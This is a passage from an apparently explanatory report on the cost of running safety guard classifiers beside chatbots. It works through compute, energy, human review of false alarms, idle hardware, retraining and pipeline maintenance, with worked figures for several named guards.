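Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those active ones. Suppose that a prompt and its reply contain 1,000 tokens. A guard that generates its verdict as text reads those 1,000 tokens and writes, for example, 12 more. An encoder only reads. For an 8-billion-parameter guard and a guarded model with 100 billion active parameters:

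1. The guarded model needs 2 × 100 billion × 1,000, or 200 trillion operations.
2. The guard needs 2 × 8 billion × 1,012, or about 16 trillion.
3. The guard therefore adds about 8%.

The table repeats the calculation for a small encoder and for a smaller guarded model.

| Guard | Added to a guarded model with 100 billion active parameters | Added to a guarded model with 8 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
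| 8-billion-parameter decoder | 8% | About 100% |
| 0.4-billion-parameter encoder | 0.4% | 5% |

An operator with an 8-billion-parameter chatbot can almost halve its total computation by replacing an 8-billion-parameter guard with a 0.4-billion-parameter one. A company with a 100-billion-parameter chatbot would save about 7%. The saving therefore matters most to small operators and to people who run models on their own devices, where memory is also scarce. At two bytes per parameter, the larger guard needs 16 gigabytes of memory, as much as the 8-billion-parameter chatbot, while the smaller one needs 0.8 gigabytes.

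A few percent can still be a large sum for a company with many users. Anthropic worked hard to cut the overhead of its classifiers from 23.7% to about 1%. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) reports that OpenAI monitors all outside use of tools by GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model since September 2026, for signs of misalignment. It also reports that OpenAI acknowledges this monitoring uses significant compute.

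The formula probably overstates the large guard's share of the cost. Generating a token usually takes more time and energy than reading one, and the chatbot generates its whole reply, whereas the guard mostly reads. The formula also overstates the difference in speed between guards. Qwen3Guard has 27 times as many parameters as GLiGuard but took only 6.6 times as long to process texts of 1,024 tokens.

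An encoder loses part of its computational advantage when it checks a reply while the chatbot is still writing. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails software checks every 200 tokens by default, according to Manohararajah and Thangarasa. An encoder has to reread everything at each check, since new words can change how it interprets earlier ones. Over a 1,000-token reply, it processes 200 + 400 + 600 + 800 + 1,000, or 3,000 tokens. A decoder can store its earlier work, so it reads each token once and generates five short verdicts. In this example, the small encoder needs about a seventh of the large decoder's computation, compared with a twentieth when both check only the finished reply.

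### How much energy does a verdict take?

Manohararajah and Thangarasa measured the energy that an Nvidia B300, a newer card than the A100, uses to generate text with general-purpose models about the size of a mid-sized guard. A 1.7-billion-parameter model generated 6.2 tokens per joule with twelve users sharing the card, and a 4-billion-parameter model generated 2.3 tokens per joule with four users. At these rates, a 14-token verdict would take about 2.3 joules from the smaller model and 6.1 from the larger one, not counting the energy needed to read the text.

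These results don't apply directly to a small encoder, which generates no text, but GLiGuard's speed gives a rough upper limit on its energy use. An A100 draws at most about 400 watts, and GLiGuard processed 253 texts a second in batches of 16, so it used at most about 1.6 joules per text. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 21 joules for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard.

For 10 million texts a day, those limits come to about 4 kilowatt-hours for GLiGuard and 58 for Qwen3Guard. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost less than 50 cents and about $6 a day, respectively. Cooling and the rest of the server would add to this, but electricity would still be a minor expense compared with renting the hardware.

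Counting arithmetic operations is a poor way to estimate energy. When the 1.7-billion-parameter model ran with a context of about 16,000 tokens, arithmetic used less than 0.3% of the card's energy. Most of the rest went on moving data and on general-purpose hardware and software. Sharing the card among twelve users instead of one cut the energy per token by 64%, but each user waited 2.5 times as long for a token.

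Manohararajah and Thangarasa work for Exstill, which is designing a chip for small models. They estimate that the chip would generate a 14-token verdict from a 4-billion-parameter guard in 1 millisecond, compared with 39 milliseconds on a B300, and use about 230 times less energy. If it works as planned, speed would be a weaker reason to choose the smallest guard. But nobody has built the chip yet, and the estimate again leaves out reading the text. They also expect better-tuned software on the B300 to roughly halve the chip's advantage.

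### When do mistakes cost more than computation?

Suppose that a service handles 10 million requests a day, of which one in a thousand is harmful. It uses a guard that catches 44.8% of harmful requests at a 1% false-positive rate, as the small encoder LeanGuard did on Na's tests. Each day, the guard:

- catches 4,480 of the 10,000 harmful requests
- misses the other 5,520
- wrongly flags 99,900 of the 9,990,000 harmless requests

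It raises 22 false alarms for every attack it catches. If a reviewer costs $20 an hour and spends 30 seconds on each flagged request, each review costs about 17 cents and the daily total is about $17,400. The reviews would take 109 people working eight hours a day.

At Majhi and colleagues' prices, DeBERTa would process the day's traffic for $77 and WildGuard for $1,408. Choosing the small guard therefore saves $1,331 a day, less than a tenth of the review bill. A large guard with the same false-positive rate would need almost as many reviews, so the review bill affects the choice only if the guards make different numbers of mistakes. The small guard costs less overall as long as:

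compute saved > extra false alarms × cost of each + extra missed attacks × cost of each

The next table shows how small an increase in mistakes would cancel the small guard's saving. The costs of each mistake are assumptions. For example, a wrongly blocked request costs 2 cents on average if it drives away one user in a thousand and each user is worth $20. The last column uses YuFeng-XGuard as the large guard. At the 51 milliseconds Minko and colleagues measured, it would cost about $172 a day, so the small guard would save only $95 a day.

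| Kind of mistake | Assumed cost | Difference that cancels a saving of $1,331 | Difference that cancels a saving of $95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False alarm that a person reviews | 17 cents | 0.08 points of false-positive rate | 0.006 points |
| False alarm that blocks a user | 2 cents | 0.67 points of false-positive rate | 0.05 points |
| Missed attack | $10 | 1.3 points of recall | 0.1 points |

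If people review the flagged requests, a small guard with a false-positive rate of 1.1% would cost more overall than WildGuard at 1%. The small guard is more likely to save money overall on a service that blocks automatically, where users can easily rephrase and a missed item is something like a swear word. It is least likely to do so where one missed attack could cost thousands of dollars.

The smaller guard sometimes makes fewer errors. On this traffic, at the same false-positive rate, LeanGuard would catch 3,470 more attacks a day than the mid-sized reasoning guard that Na tested.

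Guards with similar F1 scores can differ widely in how often they flag harmless prompts that sound harmful, so these prompts are a good test of this trade-off. On PHTest, a set of such prompts, Manohararajah and Thangarasa's 1.7-billion-parameter guard flagged 20.0% and their 4-billion-parameter guard flagged 9.8%, although the two guards' F1 scores on English prompts were less than a point apart. The larger model would add 12 milliseconds per verdict on a B300 GPU.

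If 1% of the service's harmless traffic resembled PHTest, the larger guard would avoid about 10,200 false alarms a day, saving $1,700 in reviews. It would need about 34 more hours on the card, so it would save money overall if an hour cost less than $50. On a harder set of harmless prompts, though, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard raised more false alarms than the 0.6-billion-parameter version, flagging 82.2% of the prompts compared with 72.7%.

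A large guard can also take over most of the reviewing. Running WildGuard on the 104,380 flagged requests would cost less than $15 a day, about a thousandth of the cost of having people review them all. It could clear many of the false alarms, but it couldn't catch the 5,520 attacks that the small guard had let through.

### What does idle hardware cost?

Prices per million requests assume that the machine is always busy. If a small company handled 10,000 requests a day, DeBERTa would need less than five minutes to process them, but the company would pay for the whole day. At the prices Majhi and colleagues use, a machine with a graphics card costs about $24 a day, so the company would pay $2,400 per million requests instead of $7.68.

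WildGuard needs a slightly larger machine, which costs about $29 a day. At this volume, replacing it with DeBERTa would save the company only $5 a day. A machine with an ordinary processor and no graphics card costs about $5 a day, so switching to one would save $24, and the company may already have a server with spare capacity. A small guard that runs well on ordinary processors, such as the distilled encoder, is therefore worth more to this company than a slightly faster model that needs a graphics card.

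Large services have idle hardware too, because they need enough for their busiest hour. A service that handles ten million requests a day averages 116 a second. If traffic peaks at three times that rate, the service would need two A100s for GLiGuard or 19 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, at the throughput that Zaratiana and colleagues measured in batches of 16.

A company can avoid paying for idle hardware by using a shared service that charges per request. But Majhi and colleagues estimate that the network would typically add 30 to 90 milliseconds of delay, which is more than most small guards take to run.

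### Is a small guard cheap to retrain?

Retraining a small guard takes little computation. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as running a model. Majhi and colleagues trained Mamba as a jailbreak guard on about 510,000 examples of up to 512 tokens each, and the model read each example five times. That comes to at most 1.3 billion tokens, or roughly 10^18 operations. A graphics card that performs 100 trillion operations a second would finish in under three hours. An 8-billion-parameter guard would need about 174 hours on the same card and data.

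If the card costs $2 an hour, the two training runs cost about $6 and $350. Retraining every week would cost about $300 a year for the small guard and $18,000 for the large one. That could matter to a small company, but the service with 10 million requests a day would spend $18,000 on human review of flagged requests in just over a day.

Paying people to label prompts can cost much more than computation. Llama Guard 3 took eight hours to label Cruz Filho and colleagues' 97,000 prompts, which would cost about $8 at Majhi and colleagues' price. Having people label them at 17 cents per prompt would cost about $16,000. A teacher model is the obvious choice for familiar kinds of harm, but a new attack that gets past the small guard may also get past its teacher, and then a person has to label at least some examples.

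A company that sells its guard can't use all the public data. Cruz Filho and colleagues sorted their training prompts by licence and found that 23% (22,332) came from sources that restrict commercial use. They used these prompts only in a separate research version, not in the one meant for deployment.

Training Mamba on jailbreaks made it worse at spotting toxic comments and lowered its F1 on hate speech from 0.859 to 0.803, so each retraining adds the cost of retesting. One wrong setting can also make training fail completely. When Majhi and colleagues trained DeBERTa in a 16-bit number format that couldn't hold some of the model's intermediate results, its F1 fell to almost zero. Switching to another 16-bit format fixed the problem.

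### The cost of running several components

A defence made of several small models needs people to maintain each model and the connections between them. In GuardChain, the rule for passing prompts from LightGBM to Mamba, the more expensive model, worked tolerably for jailbreaks but not for toxic comments. The system passed on any text that scored within 0.15 of LightGBM's threshold. The best threshold for toxic comments was 0.15, so every text scoring from 0 to 0.30 went to Mamba, which was 99.5% of the texts in that test. An operator who added toxicity detection without adjusting the rule would lose nearly all the savings from running LightGBM first.

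One model that does several jobs can reduce this work. With GLiNER Guard, for example, the operator doesn't need a separate model for personal data. But the system that Minko and colleagues describe still uses fixed rules to find phone numbers, card numbers and tax identifiers. It also needs extra code to join the parts of an address, because the model tends to mark the city, street and flat number separately. Without that code, the system's F1 for addresses is close to zero.
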